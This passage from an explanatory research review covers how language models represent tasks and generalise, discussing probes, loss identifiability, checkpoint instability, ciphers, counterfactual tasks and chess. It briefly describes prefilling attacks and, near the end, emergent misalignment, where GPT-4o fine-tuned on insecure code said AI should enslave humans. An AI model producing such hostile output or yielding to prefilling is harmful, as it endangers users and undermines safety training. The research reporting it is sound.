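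Both sets of taxi experiments used transformers trained only on routes. Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models, including GPT-4, on puzzles about three people in three seats. The prompt gave clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", and the model had to say whether another statement could be true. The researchers did not train the models on such puzzles. Unlike the taxi transformers, these models had to work out the situation from a text prompt.

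GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating. But when two different sets of clues allowed exactly the same arrangements, it gave consistent answers in only 21% of cases. The highest score was 53%, from a version of Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights. Each case involved five further statements, and a model failed if it was inconsistent on any of them. If errors were independent, GPT-4's score would mean it was consistent on about 73% of individual statements, which is still poor for such small puzzles.

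All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. They do show that a model can solve a puzzle when the clues are complete but still fail to keep a consistent record of the possibilities when they are incomplete.

### Orbits without Newton's laws

A stricter test is whether a model applies what it has learned to a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later paper by Vafa and others, introduces a test of this kind, called an inductive bias probe. The researchers give a trained model a little information about a new task and examine how it extrapolates. If the model has learned a particular world model, its extrapolations should follow that world model's rules.

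They applied the method to a transformer trained on the orbits of planets. The astronomer Johannes Kepler had described the shapes and timing of orbits, and Newton later explained them by a force between two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$:

$$F=\frac{G\,m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. The transformer predicted orbits very accurately. But when the researchers turned to forces, its extrapolations did not follow Newton's law. They used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law behind the model's force predictions, and the result was nonsensical.

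A simple case shows how a model can predict orbits without that law. Suppose a planet moves in a circle around its star and turns through an angle $\omega$ between observations. If $\mathbf x_t$ is its position relative to the star at observation $t$, then

$$\mathbf x_{t+1}=2\cos(\omega)\,\mathbf x_t-\mathbf x_{t-1}$$

A predictor can estimate $\cos\omega$ from three positions and then forecast the orbit exactly. The formula contains no masses and does not relate one planet's motion to another's. Under Newton's law, a planet four times as far from the same star takes eight times as long to orbit it, but a predictor that treats each orbit separately does not need this relation.

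*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why the transformer failed and notes that more data did not solve the problem. Even a transformer the size of GPT-2, trained on up to 20 billion tokens, did not develop internal representations of gravitational forces.

The failure limits what the argument from prediction can establish. Predicting an orbit may require a model to track a planet's position and velocity, which are only the current state of the source. It doesn't require a separate representation of the force, or of a law that holds for every planet. A model could therefore have a world model as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it without having learned Newtonian mechanics.

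Inductive bias probes also have practical value. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, models that did better on the probes also did better when fine-tuned on new tasks that depended on the same world model.

### Many local rules

One explanation for these mixed results is that networks rely on many local heuristics, each of which works in a limited range of situations. Nanda and colleagues found signs of this in Othello-GPT. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed all the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the whole board, which suggests that it does not always derive the moves from the full board. Late in a game there are few empty squares, and many of them are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough to identify them.

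The network still used the board, however. When the researchers edited the represented board in the second half of games, the network still averaged only 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edit. They suggest that several mechanisms contribute to the same prediction. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg similarly conclude that Othello-GPT combines a world model with brittle heuristics, and that a world model that fits only approximately should count as a partial explanation of a network's behaviour.

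A network's world model might itself be made of local rules, with the network computing the board from many rules about particular squares and their neighbours. The important question is whether those rules give the same result when different sequences of moves lead to the same position. By the compression score, they nearly always did in the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games (0.98), and almost never in the version trained on championship games (0.00). The two versions had the same architecture, so the difference must come from their training data.

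Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect general-purpose language models to have at most local world models, which explain a model's behaviour only for certain kinds of input. For example, a model might track the positions of objects in a simple story but use no such representation for other text.

### What a probe, an edit and a failed transfer establish

A successful probe shows that a simple function can recover a fact about the source from the model's activations, for inputs like those tested. If the same probe fails on an untrained network and on the raw input, training must have put the information into that form. The model may still not use that information, or may use it only in familiar situations. Probes identified the current intersection in the shortest-route taxi model 91% of the time, but that model completed only 8% of its routes when detours affected one turn in ten.

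A successful edit shows that the information affects the output. If the edit also works for states that training could not have included, as it did in Othello, the model must be applying a general procedure to the represented state. The model may still have other ways to reach the same output. An edit that changes its answers on one task also does not show that the model will use the same representation for another task.

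A failed transfer shows that the model, as trained, did not apply the expected structure to a new task. The model may never have represented that structure, or it may have represented it in a form that it did not use for the new task. Researchers may also have tested for the wrong structure, as they did when they looked for black and white discs in a network that represented "mine" and "yours". Whatever the reason, accurate predictions on the original task did not show how the model would behave on the new one.

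## Following models through training: equal loss, different generalisation

The taxi transformers almost always predicted legal turns, yet their street maps were incoherent. Developers mostly track a language model's pretraining by its average loss on held-out text, which raises the same problem. If two models with equal loss can use a prompt in different ways, the loss cannot show whether either infers the task. Researchers can look for such differences within a single training run by comparing checkpoints.

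### Different models with the same loss

In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) state the problem in terms of identifiability. A property is non-identifiable if one model has it, another lacks it, and both reach the same minimum loss. More text from the same distribution would not help to distinguish the two models.

Errors on rare prompts barely affect the average loss. In the earlier example, a large error on one context in a billion raised it by only 5 billionths of a nat, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. An error of 5 nats typically means that the model gives the right token about 1/150 of the probability it should. Prompts with errors this large would have to make up one in 5,000 contexts to raise the average loss by even 0.001 nats. Errors on prompts with a probability of zero don't affect it.

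Reizinger and colleagues tested the zero-probability case with strings such as "aabb" and "aaabbb". These strings follow two rules: they contain equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training, but a model can still satisfy the first rule by adding "bb". The researchers call this "rule extrapolation". They trained one set of transformers on the strings alone. They trained two other sets on the strings and on completions of impossible prompts. The completions broke the equal-numbers rule for one set and kept it for the other.

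| Training | Loss on held-back strings | Impossible prompts completed with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Strings only | 0.0215 ± 0.0011 | 43.7% |
| With completions that break the rule | 0.0223 ± 0.00094 | 0% |
| With completions that keep the rule | 0.0199 ± 0.00025 | 83% |

The losses differ by at most 0.0024, while the scores on the rule range from 0 to 83%. The extra training was designed to produce this contrast, so the last two rows show what is possible at a low loss but are not evidence of what ordinary training tends to produce.

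The first row is more relevant to inductive bias. Reizinger and colleagues compare its 43.7% with an untrained network's score of zero, which is easy to beat. The test used all 251 eight-letter prompts that cannot begin a valid string, and 69 of these already contain four of each letter, so a network that ended every prompt immediately would score 27%. The trained networks did better than that, although their loss did not reward them for it.

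### A near-perfect predictor that fails on prompts

Prompts with demonstrations are rare but not impossible, so in-context learning needs a separate argument. The proof in *Position* starts from the ideal predictor of Xie and colleagues, which settles on the right answer once it has enough demonstrations. It then changes this predictor only on texts that have exactly the form of $n$ demonstrations followed by a query. There it evens out the probabilities of the two likeliest answers and gives the second a slight edge, $\delta$. The altered predictor now gives the wrong answer to every such prompt, but its divergence from the original is at most

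$$\log\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\delta}\right)c^{\,n}$$

where $c<1$ is an upper limit on the probability that ordinary text moves to a delimiter at any given point. If $c$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is tiny, 30 demonstrations bring the bound down to about 0.0000000006 nats.

The altered predictor is contrived, the proof needs a new one for each value of $n$, and nobody expects training to produce one. But the proof shows that low loss alone cannot explain in-context learning. Trained models do learn from prompts, and Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive biases, which lead training to some solutions with nearly equal loss rather than others.

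The third case concerns fine-tuning. Two networks can give identical answers to every prompt and still respond differently to further training, because their weights differ. In a 2023 experiment, Liu and colleagues embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing the small one's outputs. Training the larger network normally produced a different solution with the same pretraining loss, and after fine-tuning the two solutions differed by 10% in accuracy.

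Loss is often a good guide to accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that average accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve against loss, across models of several sizes and training methods. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports exceptions among models that differed only in their weight decay. Models with lower loss usually did better on later tasks, but some with similar losses performed differently, and some with lower loss did worse. The identifiability argument is consistent with both findings, since it implies that loss is a poor guide mainly for prompts that are rare in training.

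### Six tests with a tempting wrong answer

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, looked for such trouble in the checkpoints of real language models. They used OLMo3 models with 7 and 32 billion weights and Apertus models with 8 and 70 billion. The developers have published the training data for both, along with hundreds of checkpoints for OLMo3 and more than 40 for Apertus. The main results come from OLMo3, and the Apertus models behaved similarly.

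All the checkpoints come from general pretraining on randomly shuffled text, so nobody deliberately changed the data mixture between checkpoints. These are base models, without instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so the results may not carry over to the assistants that most people use.

In each of the six tests, a shallow pattern suggests one answer and the actual task requires another.

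| Test | Demonstrations | Query | Shallow answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answer | Reviews with reversed labels | A favourable review | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answer | Algebra problems whose answer is always 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answer | Additions and subtractions whose answers are 1, 2, 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Truth | Claims that are obviously true or false | "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" | False | True |
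| Intuition | None | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Persona | 90 to 102 minor facts about one historical figure, such as the name of Hitler's dog | The name of his doctor | None fixed | Theo Morell |

In every test except the persona test, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers instead of grading written replies, so a model could not fail merely by using the wrong format.

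In the flipped-answer test, the demonstrations contradict the usual labels, so a model that keeps to those labels is ignoring evidence. In the repeated, successive and truth tests, however, both rules fit every demonstration. For example, "add one to the last answer" accounts for the answers 1, 2 and 3 as well as "do the arithmetic" does. These tests measure a model's inductive bias, meaning which rule it follows when the demonstrations fit both.

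### From 81% to zero and back

The most striking result comes from the "answer+1" version of the successive-answer test. The full prompt has 32 simple arithmetic problems with the answers 1 to 32, so a model that continues the series answers 33 regardless of the question. OLMo3-32B got 81% of the queries right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. With 494 queries, the sampling error at 81% is about 2 percentage points, far too small to explain the drop.

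Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping, and they found it in all six tests. In the persona test, OLMo3-32B named Hitler about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards. But its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. Each persona had only five test questions, so a few facts could account for much of that swing.

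Fine-tuning gave unstable results too. Training on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer.

These swings differ from the fading of general solutions in small networks, which usually lost the solution permanently. OLMo3-32B lost its general solution and regained it within 40 billion tokens. Too little training is unlikely to explain the swings, because both models had trained on 9 to 90 times the amount of text recommended by the Chinchilla rule, a standard formula for matching data to model size.

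### Four ordinary explanations

To check whether scores also fluctuate on tests without a tempting wrong answer, the researchers ran the same models on ten common datasets covering sentiment, topics, mathematics and general knowledge. The scores stayed steady. However, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that accuracy on individual tasks varies considerably between checkpoints, especially in small models, and *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) studies such variation in seven models with up to 13 billion weights.

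The comparison with common datasets also has a weakness, because tempting wrong answers could magnify a fluctuation that affects all questions. Suppose the log odds of the right answer drift up or down by 1 between checkpoints on every kind of question. The model would still get an ordinary question with average log odds of 5 right. But on a question with a tempting wrong answer and average log odds of 0, the probability of the right answer would move between 73% and 27%, so the model's answer would switch between right and wrong. Since the queries in one test share the same kind of prompt, many of them may change together. Comparing the changes in log odds on both kinds of question would show whether tempting answers magnify a general fluctuation.

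The second possibility is that accuracy exaggerates small changes, because it counts each answer as either right or wrong. Wen and colleagues therefore also plotted the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, and the swings remained. This makes it unlikely that the swings in accuracy came only from small changes in probability that switched the models' answers.

A third explanation is that each training step changes the weights enough that a checkpoint's behaviour depends on exactly when the developers saved it. The researchers trained checkpoints for one more step on random documents, with learning rates of up to 0.01, and the probabilities on their tests hardly changed. This rules out single steps as the cause, but small changes in one direction could still add up over many steps. The neighbouring checkpoints in the answer+1 example are 20 billion tokens apart, which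 would be 2,000 steps if each step used 10 million tokens.

Finally, the weights might be moving around a single good solution. If so, the average of several checkpoints should be close to it. Averaging five consecutive checkpoints of OLMo3-32B reduced the swings on the successive-answer test but did not remove them.

*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* had already described sudden rises and falls in the loss on individual texts while the loss on the whole corpus fell smoothly. The reversals in OLMo3-32B are surprising for their size and for how late in training they happen.

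### Size, and whether a model has one mode

Larger models gave the right answer more often. OLMo3-7B scored near 0% throughout pretraining on a letter-counting version of the repeated-answer test, and almost always gave the intuitive wrong answer to the bat-and-ball question. OLMo3-32B often got such questions right, but not reliably. When the prompt flipped the labels on long IMDB film reviews, the small models kept to the usual labels, while the large ones often followed the prompt.

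This comparison is between models trained on the same number of tokens, but a larger model uses more computation per token. Larger models had no advantage over smaller ones trained with the same amount of computation. Size may therefore help mainly because the larger models had received more total computation.

A model's scores on different datasets mostly don't rise and fall together during training. They should if the whole model alternates between a shallow mode and a general one, as the phrase "mode-hopping" suggests. With flipped labels, the correlation across checkpoints between scores on IMDB and SST-2, a set of short extracts from film reviews, was only 0.43. Wen and colleagues found a correlation below 0.1 between sentiment and topic datasets. Correlations were high only between paraphrased versions of the same dataset. A checkpoint can follow the prompt on one dataset and fall back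 on familiar labels on another. Correlations were higher in larger models, but the evidence still favours many separate preferences, each tied to a kind of prompt.

General solutions were not consistently simpler either. The researchers computed several measures of complexity from the models' activations and gradients, and chose the layer in which each measure best predicted the test scores. The average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, but a random measure reached 0.4 when its layer was chosen the same way. Some checkpoints that generalised well had complex activations and others had simple ones. These results make it doubtful that any simple measure of activations will show which checkpoint generalises. They do not directly contradict the theory of Wurgaft and colleagues, who measured complexity by the compressed size of a predictor's code and data.

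### Competition for capacity

Wen and colleagues suggest that limited capacity causes the switches. In their account, general circuits compete for room in the network with shallow ones that formed early in training, and the text in each stretch of training affects which ones win. This is a conjecture, because the researchers measured the models' answers and did not identify the circuits. In the first version, a May 2026 blog post, they described the modes as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits" and wrote that the data "decides" which circuits win. The abstract of the September version omits the first phrase and has "may decide" instead of "decides". Ablating induction heads and function-vector heads at neighbouring checkpoints would be a more direct test, as it would show whether the answers depend on different heads before and after a switch.

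Some experimental evidence supports the part of the conjecture that concerns data. The researchers continued training an intermediate checkpoint of OLMo3-32B on three selections of pretraining text. One was random, and the other two were text that had coincided in the original run with either more pattern-matching or more generalisation on the answer+1 test. Scores on that test kept fluctuating with the random text but settled in the intended direction with each of the other two selections.

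Training a model on selected text can therefore make its preference more stable, at least on this test. But in this experiment, which the researchers call preliminary, they used the answer+1 test both to choose the text and to measure the outcome, and it was their only target. Scores on different datasets are only weakly related, so there is little reason to expect the same selection to also make a model follow flipped labels or name Hitler's doctor.

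### Do the differences survive later training?

To see whether their tests predict anything of practical importance, Wen and colleagues chose two checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, one after 4.5 trillion tokens of training that did consistently well on the tests and one after 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly. They trained both further on the same worked solutions to mathematics problems, then tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

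After a separate round of general training, which included 1,000 safety examples among 50,000, the researchers tried prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens scored 53% for robustness, compared with 21% for the other checkpoint, and also did better than the final checkpoint of pretraining.

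This comparison rests on only two checkpoints, which differ in how long they were pretrained as well as in their test scores. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that OLMo-1B did over 2% worse on several benchmarks after instruction tuning if it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. Longer pretraining could also have hurt the later checkpoint here, although 4.9 trillion tokens is only 9% more than 4.5 trillion. Wen and colleagues tested a few more checkpoints around these two, and the one from 4.5 trillion tokens remained the best, which somewhat weakens this explanation. They also tried reinforcement learning, but it failed because the models' reasoning quickly became very short, so the comparison covers only training on worked examples.

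The paper is a recent preprint, and no published reply or direct replication seems to have appeared yet.

### Slower changes in other training runs

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, describes a more orderly development. The researchers gave models a small invented grammar, with new endings in every prompt. In one example, "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many. The prompt gives "zud-or-um" for "big one zud", and the model has to produce the form for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

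The researchers blocked the model's attention to either the misleading ending or the requested word, "many", to see which influenced the answer more. In OLMo-2-7B, the requested word became the stronger influence between 336 and 630 billion tokens. The model's accuracy in choosing among four forms did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could not reliably write the right form without options until about 3.6 trillion. The way the model used its prompt therefore changed hundreds of billions of tokens before the change showed in its answers.

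OLMo-3-7B changed in the same order. OLMo-2-13B reversed for a time, an older OLMo run repeatedly changed back and forth, and Apertus completed only part of the change. Of the 16 training runs compared with OLMo-2-7B, 11 never reached the accuracy threshold.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar order in OLMo-2. The models could already copy a label that recurs in the prompt at the first checkpoint tested, and the ability to find the right label from the item's class appeared last. The 7-billion-weight model had this ability by 630 billion tokens, but the 1-billion-weight model never developed it. The study tested only five or six checkpoints per model, spread over about 4 trillion tokens, so it would almost certainly have missed a collapse as short as the one in OLMo3-32B. A gradual trend and sudden reversals could therefore both be real.

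Yang and colleagues also produced the gap that Reizinger and colleagues described, this time in a language model. They continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, with 3% of its text replaced by synthetic documents that define invented endings and then use them. At first, the model gave the copied answer 82% of the probability it assigned to the two candidates. After 50 million tokens that share was close to zero, and by the end of training the model wrote the right form almost every time. Its loss on ordinary text had changed by less than 0.001. When they trained adapters (small sets of added weights) for five larger models on similar documents, the models mastered the invented endings, but the skill did not carry over to two other tests of combining rules.

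## Comparing behaviour with training data: how far prediction reaches

If a model's behaviour comes from its training data, someone who knew the data should be able to predict the behaviour. The four readings of the Curie prompt differ in how much that person would have to know.

| Reading | What a forecaster must know | Forecast for a rule that training text rarely illustrates |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The strings in the training text | Right only on items that the text contains |
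| Surface statistics | How often words and phrases occur, and near which others | Wrong answers that resemble common text |
| Inference over seen tasks | The latent tasks and the prior probability of each | Right once the prompt makes clear which task it is |
| Inference beyond seen tasks | The tasks, their prior and the learner's own inductive bias | Right if the learner's bias favours the general rule |

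A forecaster can meet the requirements of the first two rows by searching and counting. The third row is harder, because nobody knows how to divide a web corpus into tasks. The fourth also requires something that is not in the data. Wurgaft and colleagues could accurately forecast the behaviour of small networks partly because they had supplied the tasks and the candidate predictors themselves.

### Accuracy follows probability

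In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) based their predictions on the training objective. They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better when the task is common in that text, when the answer is probable as text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is probable. They expected this even for tasks with only one right answer, where probability should not matter.

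The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". People on online forums use this shift to hide spoilers, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. In C4, a large public collection of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13.

GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and 51% with a shift of 13. It got less than 3% right with each of the other 22 shifts, including a shift of 2. Its mistakes were often fluent. For example, it decoded one message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

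The counts predicted which three shifts GPT-4 would do well on, but not their order. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did worst on it of the three. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of documents from C4.

To test the effect of the answer's probability, they kept the shift at 13 and changed the sentences. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% for ordinary sentences to 13% for sentences with odd words in scrambled order. They explain this with Bayes' rule:

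$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\;\propto\;p(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\;p(\text{output})$$

For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second factor could not change the result. But suppose a model decodes imperfectly, and the coded letters seem to fit "jungle" nine times as well as "bridge". If "bridge" is 30 times as probable at that point in the sentence, the model will give it 3.3 times the probability of "jungle". The probability of the input had less effect. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences, its accuracy was 21% for probable ones and 11% for improbable ones.

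The table compares common and rare versions of other tasks.

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Encode a sentence | Pig Latin | 39% | An invented variant with a different ending | 13% |
| Apply a formula | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
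| Sort numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order (about as common) | 80% |

The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The two rows on sorting make it unlikely that difficulty explains the results in general, although some of the rare versions may be harder. GPT-4 was much better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse, and C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often. It was equally good at sorting numbers in either order, and the two orders are about equally common.

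These results do not fit easily with the theory that in-context learning is inference over tasks seen in training. Under that theory, a model should need more evidence to identify a task that was rare in its training data. But the prompts in the cipher test stated the shift and included a worked example, which left little doubt about the task. An ideal predictor whose training text included a shift of 2 would have decoded the message. GPT-4 apparently identified the task but could not perform it. The frequency of a task in training therefore affects how readily a model recognises the task and, separately, how well the model performs it. Xie and colleagues' theory covers only recognition, because it assumes a perfectly trained model.

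The results are also evidence that GPT-4 does not use a general decoding rule, at least when it answers without working through intermediate steps. A rule that worked for shifts of 1 and 3 should also work for 2. But McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare tasks are harder for language models, not that models cannot do them, and they deliberately used simple prompts.

A model can have learned a general rule even if its accuracy varies with word frequency. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models still prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones as the words become rarer. In one test of passive sentences, the average accuracy of seven base models fell from 80.4% with common words to 65.8% with the rarest. In a test of sentences with "there" as their subject, average accuracy rose slightly, from 86.0% to 88.6%. If rare words made models worse at grammar in general, accuracy should have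 fallen in both tests. Passive sentences depend on whether the verb can take an object, and models have less information about this for rare verbs.

### Familiar tasks under changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks while keeping the reasoning procedure much the same. For example, they asked models to add in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column that reaches nine carries a 1, so 27 plus 62 is 100. They also invented a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and swapped the starting squares of knights and bishops in chess.

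A model might fail such a test because it ignored the new rule. The researchers therefore added an easier question that depended on the same rule, such as which number comes after a given one in base 9. GPT-4 got 90% of these right.

GPT-4 was much worse at the actual additions. When asked to add two-digit numbers and reason step by step, it scored 98.2% in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It correctly predicted what a program would print 73.5% of the time with ordinary Python and 24.8% with the altered version. On a logic test, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises were changed to contradict common sense. GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 also did worse under most of the changed rules.

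Base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 8 or 16 is, but programmers use bases 8 and 16 far more often. GPT-4 added more accurately in those two than in base 9, so familiarity mattered more than similarity to base 10. The next table shows how demonstrations that included the steps of the addition changed its accuracy.

| Base | No demonstrations | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 97.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
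| 9 | 38.6% | 48.1% | 79.7% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 25.7% | 68.4% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 49.1% | 70.6% | 88.7% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that a gap of 11 to 13 percentage points remains in three of the bases and that the improvement was levelling off. But the improvement is just as important, because GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 more than doubled without any change to its weights. It could therefore apply a procedure from the prompt to sums that the prompt did not contain. Since the original prompt already named the base, the demonstrations probably helped more by showing how to do the task than by identifying it.

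The researchers reject a strict choice between reasoning and reciting. Models scored above chance on most of the changed tasks, and those that did better under the usual rules generally did better under the new ones too. The researchers also acknowledge that some changes may have made a task harder. For example, a musician asked for a melody in an unusual key might recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step.

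In both studies, the direction of an effect is easier to predict from training data than its size. Someone who knew only that base 9 is rare could have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse in base 9 than in base 10, but not that it would score 38.6% or that 16 demonstrations would raise its score to 88.4%.

### Reasoning models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their study on a preview version of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on the rare tasks as on the common ones. It scored 99.9% on forming acronyms from the second letters of words, where GPT-4 had scored 3%.

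High scores can hide a difference between common and rare tasks, but harder versions of two tests revealed one. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 sorted them better into alphabetical order than into the reverse. It was also better at decoding messages whose letters had been shifted by 13 places than by 12, though only when the message was an improbable sentence. Even when accuracy was equal, o1 sometimes used far more reasoning tokens on the rare task.

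The answer's probability still had a large effect. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. On the standard tests, reasoning had nearly removed the effect of task frequency but had reduced the effect of answer probability much less. This fits the distinction between knowing a procedure and carrying it out. Writing out the steps lets a model apply one decoding rule to any shift, but it can still make a mistake at any step by producing a more probable word than the correct one.

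*Strategy-Induct* (2026) also supports this explanation. It tests a method that derives an explicit strategy from examples and adds it to the prompt. On shift ciphers, the method helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because the strategies explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet.

The evidence on changed rules is mixed. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained by reinforcement learning on problems that stated a rule contradicting what they had learned. The model with 7 billion weights fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the one with 3 billion fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. But *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the much larger DeepSeek-R1 readily followed the prompt when it contradicted the model's stored knowledge. Besides using different models, the two tests may differ in difficulty. Accepting a surprising statement resembles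 Wu and colleagues' easier questions, which GPT-4 mostly answered correctly, while solving a problem under a new rule resembles their main tasks.

More recent models still make mistakes on questions with unusual premises. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), a test of open-ended "what if" questions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first and second, but no model came close to a perfect score. Models did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. Tracing the consequences of any complicated event is difficult, so low scores do not show that the unfamiliar premises caused the errors.

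### Unfamiliar chess positions

When a model's training data are secret, researchers need another way to estimate what is familiar to it. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) used three sets of 500 chess positions in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. The first set contained positions that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The researchers created the second by playing ten random moves for each side from the starting position. They created the third by placing both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, which produced positions that almost never occur in real games.

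GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 all played worse as the positions became less familiar. On the random positions, models with little or no reasoning chose moves about as bad as random legal ones. Newer models were better overall, but they had improved least on the least familiar positions. More reasoning also helped, but each extra token brought a smaller relative benefit on those positions.

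Pleiss and colleagues consider the number of illegal moves their best evidence of a failure to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position. That number rose sharply on unfamiliar positions. But when a player's king is under attack, most moves are illegal because the player must deal with the attack at once. Such attacks are rare in the opening and probably much more common when pieces are on random squares. Part of the increase could therefore come from positions where fewer moves are legal. Comparing positions with equal numbers of legal moves would separate the two explanations.

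The study compared Claude and Gemini with GPT-5 at their lowest reasoning settings. It therefore shows how strongly familiarity affects quick answers, but provides less evidence about what these systems can do with time to calculate.

### Chains of thought outside the training distribution

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether written reasoning generalises, using models whose training data were fully known. They trained small transformers from scratch to transform short strings of letters, for example by shifting each letter in the alphabet or moving letters to new positions, and to write out the intermediate steps. The transformers were almost perfect on transformations like those in training, but failed when the test used new combinations of transformations, different lengths or a different prompt format. A little further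 training on the new kind of problem restored much of the lost accuracy.

The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training distribution. One objection is that they tested very small models with a handful of operations. The results of Raventós and colleagues suggest that networks trained on so few tasks should memorise them, whereas a language model's training text contains a wide range of procedures. Hahn and Goyal trained small networks on more varied programs, and these networks could chain two functions that had never occurred together in training, provided the prompt showed the intermediate result.

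The experiment is therefore good evidence that writing out steps is not enough by itself to make a network generalise, but it is weak evidence about large models. The scores of o1 on rare ciphers and acronyms show that training on reasoning can greatly extend what a model does reliably.

### Facts that no training document states

Models are usually less accurate on material that is rare in their training data. In some fine-tuning experiments, however, someone who had read every training example could still have mispredicted the model's behaviour. These experiments do not involve in-context learning, but they also test whether a model infers the structure underlying a text.

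In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on scattered clues to a hidden fact. In one experiment, the training documents gave only the distances between known cities and an unnamed city labelled with a code number. After training, the model could name the city as Paris and answer questions about it, such as what people there eat. In other experiments, models trained on the results of single coin tosses could tell whether the coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition. The models did this without being shown the clues again or writing out any reasoning.

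The model could not have recalled the answer, because no document linked the code to Paris. Models did worse when given clues directly in the prompt than after fine-tuning. However, their ability to infer facts after fine-tuning was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated facts.

The experiment does not show how the model found the answer. Training on distances might have made the model's representation of the code similar to its representation of Paris, because that is the easiest way to predict the distances. This would still be inference in the sense that matters here, since the model would have combined information from many documents into one fact. But it would not require anything like deliberate deduction.

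### Broad misbehaviour from narrow data

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws, without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. It gave such harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was much lower on a broader set of questions.

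Two controls did not produce this effect. One fine-tuned the model on secure code, and the other used the same insecure code but with user requests explaining that it was for a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore cannot account for the change, and what it implied about the assistant's intentions seems to have mattered.

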